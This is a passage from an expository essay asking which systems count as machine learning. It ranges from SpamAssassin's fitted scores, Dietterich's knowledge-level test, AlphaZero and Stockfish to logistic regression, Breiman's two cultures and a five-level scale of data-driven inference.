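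SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, has worked this way for years. People write rules that each look for one sign of spam, and every rule that matches a message adds its score to a total. By default, a total of 5 marks the message as spam. For version 3.2.0, a fitting program could change the scores of 590 rules, while the developers fixed the scores of another 70 themselves. Early versions set the scores with a genetic algorithm, which breeds better solutions from a varied population, and version 3.0.0 switched to a perceptron, a single artificial neuron. The data for fitting the scores came from about 15 volunteers who had sorted roughly a million real messages by hand, according to SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*.

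Whether a message counts as spam depends on the rules' scores as well as on which rules it matches. SpamAssassin's score file lists up to four scores for each rule, for four configurations of the filter. In the first configuration, the rule DEAR_FRIEND adds 2.683 and MONEY_BACK adds 2.910, so a message that matches only these two reaches 5.593 and counts as spam. In the fourth, the same two rules add up to 3.809 and the message gets through.

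The developers also limited the scores that fitting could produce. A rule that detects spam must have a positive score, since spammers would otherwise learn to trigger it on purpose. No single rule may score more than 5, and a rule that matches fewer than one message in 10,000 gets 0. When one rule performed badly in 2019, a maintainer replaced its fitted scores, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.8, with 0.1. As in Samuel's work, people chose the features and data set most of the weights. Calling SpamAssassin a rule-based system describes its rules accurately but leaves out the 590 scores that were fitted to mail.

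### Rules that no person wrote

In all these systems a person or an induction program produced the rules. Since 2023, language models have been another source. In FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, a language model proposed short programs, and a scorer ran them and kept the best. Its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) works on larger pieces of code. The user writes a problem statement and supplies a first program, which *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes as typically naive, and an evaluator that scores any candidate program.

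In the loop that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, the system then takes programs from its database, puts them into prompts and asks language models to modify them. It compiles, scores and ranks the results, and returns only the best correct programs to the database for the next round. It also keeps some variety in the database so that the search does not settle too early on one idea. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. Subject experts using AlphaEvolve still spent many months finding the constraints and scores that steered it towards valid solutions.

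One example from November 2026 is a program that plays Craftax, a survival game that builds a new world for every player. The player has 100,000 actions to gather resources, make tools, fight, and descend through eight increasingly difficult levels. Gallego (2026), in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, had coding agents (language models that write and run code by themselves) develop the player as an ordinary C program. The agents ran on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and could read the game's source code and test each edit in simulation. The finished program sees only what a player would see and calls no language model.

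The agents' results depended on which outcomes Gallego scored. When the feedback covered only whole games, the program reached the last floor in 0.29% of 2,048 new worlds. Feedback on each floor separately raised this to 10.45%. But Gallego found that edits that helped the program reach the next floor tended to reduce its chance of reaching the last one, because a player can arrive quickly but in too poor a condition to continue. Restarting from saved positions and counting only arrivals at the last floor, then organising the work around goals that span several floors, raised the figure to 30.18%. Further work on the program's separate modules and its estimates of hidden facts, such as incoming damage, raised it to 50.49%, and the program beat the final boss in 28% of worlds.

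Gallego then split the program into a list of rules and a fixed engine that contains the maps, memory and skills. The engine checks the rules in order of priority, with survival and combat near the top, until one matches and produces an action. MYCIN also separated its rules from its engine, although its engine chained rules together and this one does not.

Gallego's player has the form of a rule-based system, but it counts as learned because of how its rules were produced. Simulated games determined which edits to the rules were kept. Because no expert had written the rules, Gallego tested them on unseen worlds, as one would test a trained classifier. Mitchell's definition also fits, with the simulated games as the experience *E* and arrivals at the last floor as the performance measure *P*. The AI Act's exclusion for rules "defined solely by natural persons" also depends on where the rules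 came from, so it would not cover this rule list.

Whether this counts as machine learning is less clear when the agent writes good rules without any trials. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave a coding agent the source code of various games and control tasks and had it write decision rules. The rules matched or beat programs trained by reinforcement learning, with far less experience of the tasks, and for some tasks the agent needed no trial runs. In those cases it wrote the rules from the source code without any data from the task, much as a human programmer works from a rulebook.

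The argument about the expert's experience is stronger here, because the expert is a machine that did learn from data, which may even have included other people's programs for the same public benchmarks. But if that made the rules learned, every payroll program that a language model drafts would be a learned system too, and the term would again distinguish nothing. It seems better to say that a learned system wrote these rules, and that they are neither hand-written nor learned from the task.

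A neural network can also be written directly instead of trained. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), language models read the mechanics of an unpublished game and wrote out the weights of neural networks that play it, which the paper calls "programs in network form". The paper also examined 21 networks from earlier work of this kind and found that 99% of the parameters were exactly zero and most of the rest were small integers or powers of two. Training does not usually produce weights like these. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) defines the method to forbid gradient descent, random search and even testing a network and revising it. Each of its ten networks comes with a test confirming that it contains no trainable parameters.

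## Heuristic search and programs that only get faster

A program that searches for its answers can improve without receiving any new information. It can save earlier results, or build shortcuts that let it skip parts of the search, and so reach the same answers sooner. This is learning under Simon's definition because performance improves. Someone who thinks of learning as finding something out could object that the program could already give those answers, only more slowly.

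Dietterich (1986) turned this objection into a test in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*. He later rewrote the paper as a chapter, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, to correct some imprecision, and the chapter's version of the test is easier to apply.

### What a program could work out

Dietterich started from a 1981 proposal by Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, to describe a program by its goals and knowledge and ignore how its code works. The description assumes that the program is rational, meaning that if it knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. An observer can also work backwards from what a system does to what it must know. In Dietterich's example, the cartoon cat Garfield opens the refrigerator and eats everything inside. The natural explanation is that he wants food and knows that refrigerators contain it, so one can expect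 him to do it again.

Real programs often fail to act on what follows from their knowledge, because working it out would take too long. Anyone who knows the rules of chess has enough information to play perfectly, but nobody does. Dietterich's test therefore assumes unlimited computing, and it has three steps.

1. Take the program at one moment, imagine that it has unlimited time and memory before it acts, and describe what it knows from what it would then do.
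2. Do the same at a later moment, after the program has changed.
3. Compare the descriptions. If they differ, the program has learned at the knowledge level. If they are the same and the program has only become more efficient, it has learned at the symbol level.

Nobody can run a program forever, but its code often shows whether more time would change its choices. In 1986 Dietterich counted only gains in knowledge as learning at the knowledge level, which excluded programs that forgot something or exchanged one belief for another, but the chapter counts any change.

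### Stacking objects, Homer's mortality and pretty squares

The chapter applies the test to three programs, starting with one that judges whether it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with a theory from which it can prove the answer for any pair of objects, though slowly. A user then shows it a safe pair, in which the upper object has a volume of 3 and a density of 2 and the lower one a volume of 5 and a density of 4. The program proves that the pair is safe, keeps only the facts the proof needed, and derives the rule that *x* can go on *y* if volume times density is smaller for *x* than for *y*. In this pair, the products are 6 and 20. For later pairs, the program applies the rule and skips the proof.

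Researchers call this method explanation-based learning. Ellman (1987), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, illustrates it with the card game hearts, in which players try not to win tricks that contain hearts. A student watches a teacher who holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts and must follow an eight of hearts. The teacher plays the seven. The student reasons that it is best to lose this trick, that high cards are dangerous to keep, and that the seven is the highest heart certain to lose. This explanation doesn't depend on the trick number, the scores or the teacher's other cards, so the student drops them and keeps the general rule of playing the highest legal card that is sure to lose a trick containing hearts. One example is enough because the student already knows the rules and the aim of the game.

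By Dietterich's test the stacking program has learned only at the symbol level, because with unlimited time it would have given the same answer for every pair before it saw the example. A theory that can explain an example can often generate one too, but Ellman argues that such a program still benefits from being given one, because checking a solution can be much easier than finding it. Confirming that eight queens on a chessboard do not attack one another takes little work, but finding such an arrangement takes far more, so a teacher who supplies one saves the program a long search.

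Prolog, a programming language that answers questions from stored facts and rules, gives the opposite result. Suppose a user enters that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. Prolog answers "yes" when asked whether Socrates is mortal and "no" when asked about Homer, which here means only that it cannot tell. The user then adds that Homer is a man, and the answer about Homer becomes "yes". Prolog could not have derived that answer from the earlier facts, however long it ran, so it has learned at the knowledge level. Dietterich acknowledged that people do not usually regard such systems as learning systems, which is the same problem Mitchell's definition had with databases.

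The last program, Ross Quinlan's ID3, learns to classify objects from examples. It builds a decision tree, a series of questions about an object's features that ends in a class. In Dietterich's session each object is red or black, small or large, and a circle or a square. The user first gives ID3 a small red square labelled "pretty". ID3 then classifies everything as pretty, including a large black circle. After the user adds a large black square labelled "ugly", ID3 splits on colour and classifies red things as pretty and black things, including the circle, as ugly. It could equally well have split on size, since the two examples differ in both.

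| Object | Judged by colour | Judged by size |
|---|---|---|
| Small red square (labelled pretty) | Pretty | Pretty |
| Large black square (labelled ugly) | Ugly | Ugly |
| Large black circle | Ugly | Ugly |
| Small black circle | Ugly | Pretty |
| Large red circle | Pretty | Ugly |

The two rules agree about the large black circle but disagree about the objects in the last two rows, and the examples do not show which rule is right.

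### Why inductive learners have no specification

ID3 clearly learns at the knowledge level, because after the examples it gives answers that no amount of computing could have produced before them. Prolog's new answer about Homer follows logically from what the user typed in, so an observer who knows those facts can predict it. ID3's rule does not follow logically from its examples, so to predict it an observer also has to look inside the program and find that it prefers the smallest tree that fits the data, a preference researchers call a bias.

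Dietterich tried to describe the bias as something ID3 knew from the start, but the description failed. If ID3 began with the knowledge that either all objects are pretty or all are ugly, its first conclusion would be a sound deduction, but the second example would contradict that knowledge. The 1986 paper makes the same point about AQ11, the program that induced the soybean rules. To treat its rules as deductions, we would have to suppose that AQ11 already knew something about soybeans and about every other subject to which people applied it, which Dietterich called absurd.

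He concluded that inductive learners have no specification of correct behaviour, meaning a statement of what the program ought to do that is independent of the program itself. The stacking program has one in its original theory, and anyone can check whether the faster rule agrees with it. A pathologist can still examine a soybean plant and reject an inductive learner's diagnosis. But there is no specification of which rule a program should draw from a given set of examples, so there is no standard by which to call ID3's preference for colour a mistake when it makes that choice.

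People therefore judge such programs by how well they work in particular settings, either by testing them on data or by proving guarantees, like Valiant's, that hold under stated assumptions. Dietterich warned that a method which does well in one domain is likely to do badly in others. He also defended induction against researchers who preferred explanation-based methods because those methods' generalisations were logically justified. The stacking program can justify its rule because it already had the answer, whereas a program acquiring knowledge from outside does not have it yet.

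### Stored positions and learned clauses

In rote learning, Samuel's checkers program saved positions with the scores its own search had given them. With unlimited time, the program could follow every game to its end and would not need the stored scores, so rote learning is symbol-level learning by Dietterich's test.

That verdict holds only if unlimited time would also remove the rules for when the program stops looking ahead. If those rules stay, the program still stops after a few moves, however much time it has. A stored score can then change its choice of move by bringing in the result of a deeper search, so rote learning counts as knowledge-level learning. Samuel adopted the stopping rules because the computer was slow and its memory small, which is a good reason to remove them. But the test includes no way to decide which parts of a program exist only because of hardware limits, and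 for many search programs this is a matter of judgement.

Clause learning is an easier case. Engineers use logic solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs and scheduling. A solver receives a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that satisfy all of them. Suppose the list contains three conditions: if *a* and *d* are true, then *b* is true; if *a* and *d* are true, then *c* is true; and *b* and *c* are not both true. A modern solver might proceed like this.

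1. It guesses that *a* is true, then that *e* is true, then that *d* is true.
2. It works out the consequences. Both *b* and *c* must be true, which breaks the third condition.
3. It traces the conflict back to its causes, and finds that the guesses about *a* and *d* led to it and the guess about *e* did not.
4. It adds a new condition, that *a* and *d* are not both true, returns to its guess about *a*, and sets *d* to false.

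Solvers write their conditions as clauses, hence the name. The new clause saves the solver from trying any later combination in which *a* and *d* are both true, whatever the values of *e* and the other variables. An older technique, dependency-directed backtracking, also generalises from failed searches, and Ellman regarded it as a kind of explanation-based learning. Much like the hearts student, the learner keeps only the facts that the explanation used.

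The new clause follows from the three original conditions, so it adds nothing at the knowledge level. Solvers routinely delete learned clauses to save memory, and this cannot make a correct answer wrong. Whether to call this machine learning is partly a matter of habit. Solver developers freely use the word "learning", but few would say they work on machine learning. Clause learning wouldn't count under Scott's definition, since the clause adds no information about the world beyond what the user supplied.

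### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. In their paper *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute the win to factors including a chess search engine on a single chip, many such chips working in parallel, search extensions (which follow some lines of play further than others) and a complex evaluation function. That function added up values for about 8,000 patterns on the board. The team chose most of the patterns and values by hand, and used automatic methods to examine or adjust some of them.

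Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, was partly a learned system. According to *DT eval tune*, a note that accompanies the tuning program's code, the team automatically adjusted Deep Thought's evaluation parameters using about 868 grandmaster games, and last ran the program in the summer of 1988. Deep Blue was mostly hand-written, and neither its patterns nor their values changed as it searched. Its strength against Kasparov came largely from examining more than a hundred million positions a second, not from learning.

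AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind presented in full in 2018, is harder to classify. It started with the rules of chess and no human games. Its neural network takes a position and estimates the likely result, and it gives each legal move a probability that indicates how promising the move is. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. It spends most of its effort on moves that have a high probability or have turned out well so far, and some on moves that it has hardly tried. AlphaZero then plays a move that the search has explored a great deal.

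AlphaZero trained its network by playing millions of games against itself. It adjusted the network to bring the estimated result closer to the game's actual result, and the move probabilities closer to the share of search effort each move had received. A better network improved the search, which in turn provided better targets for the network. Samuel had also used a deeper search to correct a quick estimate, but he supplied the features himself, whereas AlphaZero's network learned its own.

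Dietterich wrote some thirty years before AlphaZero, so applying his test to it extends his reasoning. The rules of chess determine perfect play in every position, and AlphaZero had the rules from the beginning. With unlimited search, it would have played perfectly before its first training game, so training added nothing at the knowledge level. Dietterich also says that a program can't learn at that level without input from its environment, and self-play happens inside the system. AlphaZero made some random choices during self-play, which he would count as input, but they would not change what unlimited search finds. By his test, AlphaZero seems to have gained speed but no knowledge.

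Dietterich had found the same problem in human learning. A grandmaster who spends years studying chess learns only at the symbol level, because the rules already determine everything there is to learn. In 1986 he called this result "very unsatisfying" and suggested treating the grandmaster as two systems. One contains the rules and could in principle search every game to its end. The other is a store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions, which grows with study and so learns at the knowledge level.

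AlphaZero divides neatly in the same way, into the search and the network. Before training, the network's estimates were worthless. Afterwards it could judge positions that had never come up in its games. Like ID3, it had generalised from a sample, and its estimates could be wrong. The problem with this solution is that almost anything learns at the knowledge level if one draws the boundary tightly enough. Even a simple memory unit does, according to the chapter, since its output depends on its earlier input. Dietterich's test therefore gives a definite answer only after someone has decided which system to apply it to.

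The result for AlphaZero is better evidence that the test is flawed than that AlphaZero didn't learn. By the same standard, a mathematician who proves a theorem from familiar axioms has learned nothing, and "learning" loses much of its ordinary meaning. "Speed" is also an odd name for what AlphaZero gained. In its 2018 match against the chess engine Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it won because it concentrated its search on better moves.

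Still, the test draws an important distinction between AlphaZero and ID3. Chess has a standard of correct play that does not depend on the program, even though nobody can compute it for most positions, whereas ID3 has no such standard even with unlimited computing.

### When computing time is limited

The opposing view is that unlimited computing is the wrong assumption, because no learner has it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that AlphaZero seems to contradict standard information theory, which says that a fixed procedure applied to existing data cannot create information. AlphaZero began as a small program and ended with megabytes of insight into openings, tactics and strategy in its network's weights. The paper attributes the puzzle to the assumption that whoever looks at the program can compute without limit. For someone with limited computing, a description of the AlphaZero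 algorithm is very different from the result of running it for thousands of hours on Google's specialised AI chips. On this account, the trained network contains information that the untrained program lacked, relative to anyone who could not do the computing themselves.

Natarajan (1989) had taken the same side decades earlier in *On Learning from Exercises*, a formal study of learning to solve problems faster. The paper uses symbolic integration, or finding a formula for an integral, as an example. A student with the definitions and a table of standard integrals has all the information needed to solve any solvable problem, but still needs to study examples and build up rules of thumb to solve problems quickly. Natarajan proposed treating this improvement as learning in its own right, with a theory like Valiant's.

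Tadepalli and Natarajan developed the theory further in *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions*. The learner receives the goal and the permitted steps, along with randomly chosen problems and a teacher's solutions to them. Trying every possibility could already solve such problems, but slowly. The learner must produce a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of quantities such as the size of the problem. As in Valiant's theory, the result need only be probably approximately correct, so the method may fail on a few of the problems that the teacher can solve. The learner itself must also run in polynomial time and use only a polynomial number of examples.

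For many kinds of method, the formula that gave 140 e-mails for the spam filter also gives a sufficient number of solved problems, if we replace the number of rules with the number of methods the learner can choose from. With 2<sup>100</sup> possible methods and the same ε and δ as for the filter, 724 solved problems are enough. The guarantee requires that one of these methods solves every problem as the teacher does, and that the learner can find a method consistent with all the examples in reasonable time.

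This definition excludes the faster computer that was a counterexample to Simon's. A new machine or a compiler that produces faster code may halve the running time, but it does not change how that time grows as problems get larger. Tadepalli and Natarajan focused on cases in which learning turns exponential growth into polynomial growth. The learner needs examples because finding a fast method from the problem description alone can take far too long.

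Natarajan also proved that the conditions that make learning possible from solved problems are sufficient when the learner receives unsolved exercises, chosen to be useful, and solves them in order from easiest to hardest. This is closer to AlphaZero's situation, since AlphaZero also had to produce its own solutions. But neither theorem applies to AlphaZero directly. Ordinary chess has a board of fixed size, so problem size doesn't grow, and nobody has proved that self-play finds an approximately correct method.

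Learned shortcuts do not always save time. Each rule takes time to check and may open another branch of the search. Tadepalli and Natarajan report a theorem by other researchers that a single redundant rule can exponentially increase the computation needed for proofs, even when the rule itself takes constant time to check. Dietterich gives an example from integration. From the integral of 5*x*, a program may learn always to move a constant outside the integral sign. Given the integral of 0 × *x*<sup>2</sup>, it would then integrate *x*<sup>2</sup> before multiplying the result by zero.

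There is a good case for counting some improvements in speed as learning, if the program made them from its own experience and they change how it approaches new problems. Learned clauses and Samuel's stored positions meet these conditions to some degree, AlphaZero meets them fully, and Deep Blue's fast chips do not meet them.

### Stockfish's change of evaluation

Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers develop, moved from a hand-written evaluation function to a trained one while remaining a search program. The original function scored chess concepts that experts had chosen. *stockfish 12 released* (2020) describes it as "handcrafted by experts, tested and tuned using fishtest", the project's system for testing changes by playing large numbers of games. Even the hand-written version therefore contained numbers that came partly from game results.

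The replacement was a neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", which programmers had first used for shogi, or Japanese chess. A move usually changes only a few things on the board, so the engine recalculates only part of the network and can run it quickly on an ordinary processor. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Hisayori Noda, known as Nodchip, brought NNUE to Stockfish in 2019. The developers trained it on evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, so the network learned to estimate quickly what a slower search would find, as Samuel's program had.

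The network became part of the main version of Stockfish on August 6, 2020, alongside the old evaluation. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 very fast games in which the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is 63% of the possible points, or a lead of about 93 on the Elo scale used for chess ratings.

| Version | Date | How it scored positions |
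|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11 | January 2020 | Hand-written evaluation, tuned with test games |
| Stockfish 12 | September 2020 | Network added to the hand-written evaluation |
| Stockfish 14 | July 2021 | Improved network, trained with data from Leela Chess Zero |
| Stockfish 16.1 | February 2024 | Networks only |
| Stockfish 19 | 2026 | One network, trained on hundreds of billions of positions |

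Some of what AlphaZero's approach discovers has passed into Stockfish through training data from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method. For Stockfish 19, a Leela network rescored all the training positions. The Chess Programming Wiki dates the removal of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation to version 16, released in June 2023, but Stockfish's announcement places it in 16.1.

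By Dietterich's test, the complete engine learned nothing at the knowledge level in these years, since any version would play perfectly if it could search without limit. Yet version 14 was already at least 400 Elo points ahead of Stockfish 7, from 2016, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 91%. Part of that gap comes from improvements to the search rather than from the network. The network, which was trained on data, replaced an evaluation function that people had mostly written by hand. Stockfish is therefore now a learned system, but it is not adaptive, because the network does not change during play.

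Stockfish still depends heavily on search. On the most powerful hardware, version 18 can examine more than 500 million positions a second, several times as many as Deep Blue. Stockfish has also used a trained network since version 12, which replaced version 11 later the same year. People who don't count chess engines as machine learning usually have in mind a program like Stockfish 11.

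## Logistic regression and other simple statistical classifiers

Logistic regression uses a short formula whose numbers come from data, with no hand-written rules or search. Banks use it to estimate how likely borrowers are to repay, and medical researchers use it to estimate how likely patients are to survive. Many statisticians insist that it is not machine learning, although it seems to be a clear case of a program that gets its behaviour from data.

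### The formula and a small example

Logistic regression estimates the probability that a case belongs to one of two classes. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, as Samuel's evaluation function did, then converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

*z* = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Suppose a bank estimates the probability that a customer will default on a loan from two features, the number of late payments in the past two years and the share of the credit limit used. With invented weights of 0.8 and 2, and *b* = −3, a customer with one late payment who has used half the limit gets *z* = −3 + 0.8 + 1 = −1.2, so *p* is about 0.23. A customer with three late payments who has used 90% of the limit gets *z* = 1.2, so *p* is about 0.77.

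The weights are easy to interpret. The odds of default, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e<sup>*z*</sup>, so each extra late payment multiplies the odds by e<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 2.2, whatever the values of the other features.

To fit the weights, a program needs past customers whose outcomes it knows. Let *y* be 1 for a customer who defaulted and 0 for one who did not. The usual measure of error, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to what actually happened. If the first customer above did default, the error is −ln 0.23, or about 1.46. Gradient descent reduces the error by moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. The slope of the error with respect to *p* is (*p* − *y*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), and the slope of *p* with respect to *z* is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplied together, they leave *p* − *y*, so the slope for each weight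 is

(*p* − *y*) × *x*.

For this customer *p* − *y* is −0.77. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on late payments rises from 0.8 to 0.88, the weight on credit use from 2 to 2.04, and *b* from −3 to −2.92. The same customer now gets a probability of 26%. The program repeats this over all the past customers until the weights almost stop changing.

A unit in a neural network can do the same calculation as logistic regression. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the total through a curve, often the logistic curve. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the final error. With only one unit, there are no earlier layers to pass the error back to, so the method reduces to the formula above.

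Statisticians describe this fitting as maximum likelihood estimation, which means finding the weights that make the observed outcomes most probable. *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms* (2014) points out that cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of that likelihood, and that backpropagation carries out maximum-likelihood estimation for a whole network. Statistical software usually fits logistic regression with a faster procedure than gradient descent, but in ordinary cases both reach the same weights because the error has a single lowest point.

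### If the large network learns

One argument for counting logistic regression as machine learning is that it is equivalent to a neural network with one unit. A large network is generally said to learn when its weights are fitted to data, and a one-unit network can be fitted by the same calculation, so it learns too.

A slightly larger network makes the argument more vivid. Suppose a payment is suspicious when exactly one of two things is foreign, the card or the delivery address. A single logistic regression on these two features can't express this. If a foreign card raises the probability and a foreign address raises it too, having both must raise it further. Three logistic regressions can do it together:

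- The first computes *z* = 8 × card − 4 × address − 6, which gives 0.88 when only the card is foreign and at most 0.12 otherwise.
- The second does the same with card and address exchanged.
- The third adds the two outputs and subtracts 0.5, and its probability is above one half only when exactly one of the two is foreign.

This is a small neural network made up entirely of logistic regressions. *A step-by-step guide to transformers*, a course from the University of Alicante, calls logistic regression the "little brother" of the neural network family, though it adds that people don't generally count logistic regression as a neural network.

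The argument also applies to simpler models. If we remove both of the bank's features and keep only *b*, training stops when *p* equals the share of past customers who defaulted, so the "model" is an average. If fitting a logistic regression is learning, then so is computing an average to predict the next case. One can accept this conclusion, which is consistent with Mitchell's definition because the estimate improves with more customers. Or one can reply that small differences add up, as grains of sand add up to a heap. The three-unit network can do something a single unit cannot, because it makes its own intermediate features. The argument shows that the fitting procedure is the same for both, but their results could still differ enough to deserve different names.

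### What statisticians object to

One objection to counting logistic regression as machine learning is that people fix its form in advance. They choose the features and assume that their effects add up, so the data can only set the weights. But people also fix the layout of a neural network before training it, although that layout can express more. A statistician could handle the foreign payments by adding a third feature, card × address, whereas a network can learn such combinations from the data. If hand-chosen features disqualified a program, they would also disqualify Samuel's checkers player.

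Logistic regression's origin in statistics is another objection to counting it as machine learning, but it doesn't show that fitting the model isn't learning. According to *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), Berkson applied the logistic function to organisms' responses to a dose in 1944, and Cox analysed yes-or-no outcomes with several features in 1958, the year before Samuel's paper. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which goes back to Cauchy in 1847, and they are still considered to learn.

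Some machine learning researchers think the dispute rests on the mistaken premise that the name was meant to set the field apart from statistics. When Samuel used it, the alternative was writing out a program's behaviour in detail, and much of AI relied on logic rather than data. On this view, machine learning means building programs that improve with data, and it includes any statistical method that helps, which is why introductory courses teach regression. *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025) partly supports this view from the statisticians' side, reporting that by the 1990s the methods and principles of the two fields had turned out to be closely related, "if not identical". It also maintains that statistics does not share the goal of imitating humans to build autonomous learning systems.

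That explains well why the same formula appears in both fields' textbooks. It also suggests that the label should depend on how the formula is used. A bank that puts a logistic regression into its loan software has built a program that learned from data, but a researcher who fits the same formula to find out whether a drug helps, and publishes the weight on the drug, has not built a program.

### Breiman's two cultures

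The statistician Leo Breiman had made purpose central to the dispute two decades earlier. His paper *Statistical Modeling* (2001) described two cultures. In the data modelling culture, analysts assume that a particular kind of random process produced the data, estimate its parameters, and check whether the model fits. Breiman placed logistic regression in this culture and estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to it. In the algorithmic modelling culture, analysts treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy on new data. He placed decision trees and neural networks in this culture, which he thought included 2% of statisticians and many people in other fields.

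Breiman thought his colleagues were drawing conclusions from models that predicted badly. One of his examples was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 features recorded for each. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4% of the time, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, 12.3%. Judging by the logistic regression's weights, features 7 and 11 were important, but a logistic regression using only those two was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting that everyone survives. In the random forest, features 12 and 17 seemed important instead.

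In the same example, logistic regression using feature 12 alone was wrong 15.7% of the time, which is better than with all 19 features. So part of its poor result came from Breiman including every feature and not adjusting for the small number of patients.

The journal printed the paper with replies, including one from Cox, who wrote the 1958 work. He accepted that a purely empirical approach is sometimes better, for example in forecasting floods as they happen. But he argued that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how many cancers would be avoided if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays, and that such predictions require some understanding of the underlying process.

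Bruce Hoadley, who worked at Fair, Isaac, a company known for credit scoring, used logistic regression in a way that fits neither of Breiman's cultures. Only one of his model's 162 weights was statistically significant, which the data modelling culture would consider a serious flaw. Hoadley judged the model by its accuracy on new customers, and it slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. He wrote that he had to ignore the conventional wisdom about logistic regression to get this result. Breiman's cultures therefore distinguish people and their habits quite well, but people in either culture can use the same formula.

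### Harrell's criteria

In *Road Map for Choosing Between Statistical Modeling and Machine Learning*, the biostatistician Frank Harrell prefers to classify the methods themselves, based on three considerations.

- **Uncertainty.** Statistical models specify probabilities for how the data arise.
- **Structure.** They typically start by assuming that the effects of the features add up.
- **Empiricism.** Machine learning allows complicated combinations of features that nobody specified beforehand, while statistical models have particular parameters of special interest, such as the effect of a treatment.

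By all three, logistic regression is a statistical model, and Harrell states outright that regression models are not machine learning.

The criterion of uncertainty separates statistical models from machine learning less cleanly than it seems to, because a neural network trained with cross-entropy also outputs probabilities, and its training maximises the same likelihood as logistic regression. The other two criteria mark a real difference, though one of degree, and Harrell draws useful advice from them. He estimates that if effects mostly add up, a statistical model typically needs about 20 events (cases in which the outcome occurs) for each candidate feature, and machine learning about 200. A bank with ten features would need about 200 past defaults for a statistical model and 2,000 for machine learning.

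Harrell conceded some truth in the complaint that he had created a false dichotomy, and noted that neural networks and regression overlap. He also quoted Mitchell's definition with approval, although a logistic regression that gets more accurate with more data satisfies it.

The definition of machine learning affects what people find when they study the field. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of scientific publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine learning techniques, and found 4.9 million publications that mentioned at least one. Logistic regression was the most frequent technique, appearing in 11% of the publications, ahead of the phrase "machine learning" at 8%. The researchers nevertheless labelled its purpose as inference, meaning understanding how things are related, rather than prediction. Logistic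 regression's share has been falling since 2016 as deep learning has grown. Someone who agreed with Harrell would leave out many of these papers and would date the arrival of machine learning in medicine much later.

### From a spectrum to five levels

Beam and Kohane (2018), in *Big Data and Machine Learning in Health Care*, placed health-care tools on a spectrum that runs from people making the decisions about a model to the machine making them. Black (2018), in *Demystifying Big Data and Machine Learning for Healthcare*, quotes their view that there is "never a specific threshold" at which a model becomes machine learning. The spectrum fits the one-unit and three-unit networks well, but it is less help to someone who must answer yes or no, such as a bank working out whether the AI Act covers its credit scores.

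Poretschkin and Naeven, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems in Germany, divided the spectrum into steps with that question in mind. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (June 2026), they took up Breiman's distinction and asked how data shape the function that turns inputs into outputs. Their scale has five levels, one of which has two parts.

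| Level | What the data do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fixed mapping | Nothing, because people specify the whole function | Hand-written rules, averages and counts |
| 1. Fitted parameters | Set the numbers in a formula that people chose | Linear and logistic regression |
| 2. Selection among given structures | Pick from alternatives that people listed | Regression with automatic choice of features |
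| 3a. Explicit construction | Build rules or trees that a person can read | Decision trees, rule learning |
| 3b. Implicit construction | Determine the output through similarity to stored cases | Nearest neighbours |
| 4. Construction of the representation | Produce the features themselves | Deep neural networks, language models |

Samuel's checkers program would be at level 2, because it set its weights and swapped features in and out of a list he had written. The soybean rules that a program induced from examples would be at level 3a.

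Naive Bayes, a simple classifier long used to filter spam, is not among the paper's examples. It counts how often each feature occurs in each class, then multiplies the frequencies together as if the features were independent. A message containing "free" and "winner" gets a high spam score if both words are much more common in spam than in other mail. Naive Bayes belongs at level 1 because people choose the formula and only the frequencies come from the data.

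Averages are harder to place. A shop that reports last month's average sale is describing its data, which seems to be level 0. If the shop uses that average to predict next month's sales, the average is a parameter fitted to data, like *b* in the logistic regression with no features, so it is level 1 by the scale's definition.

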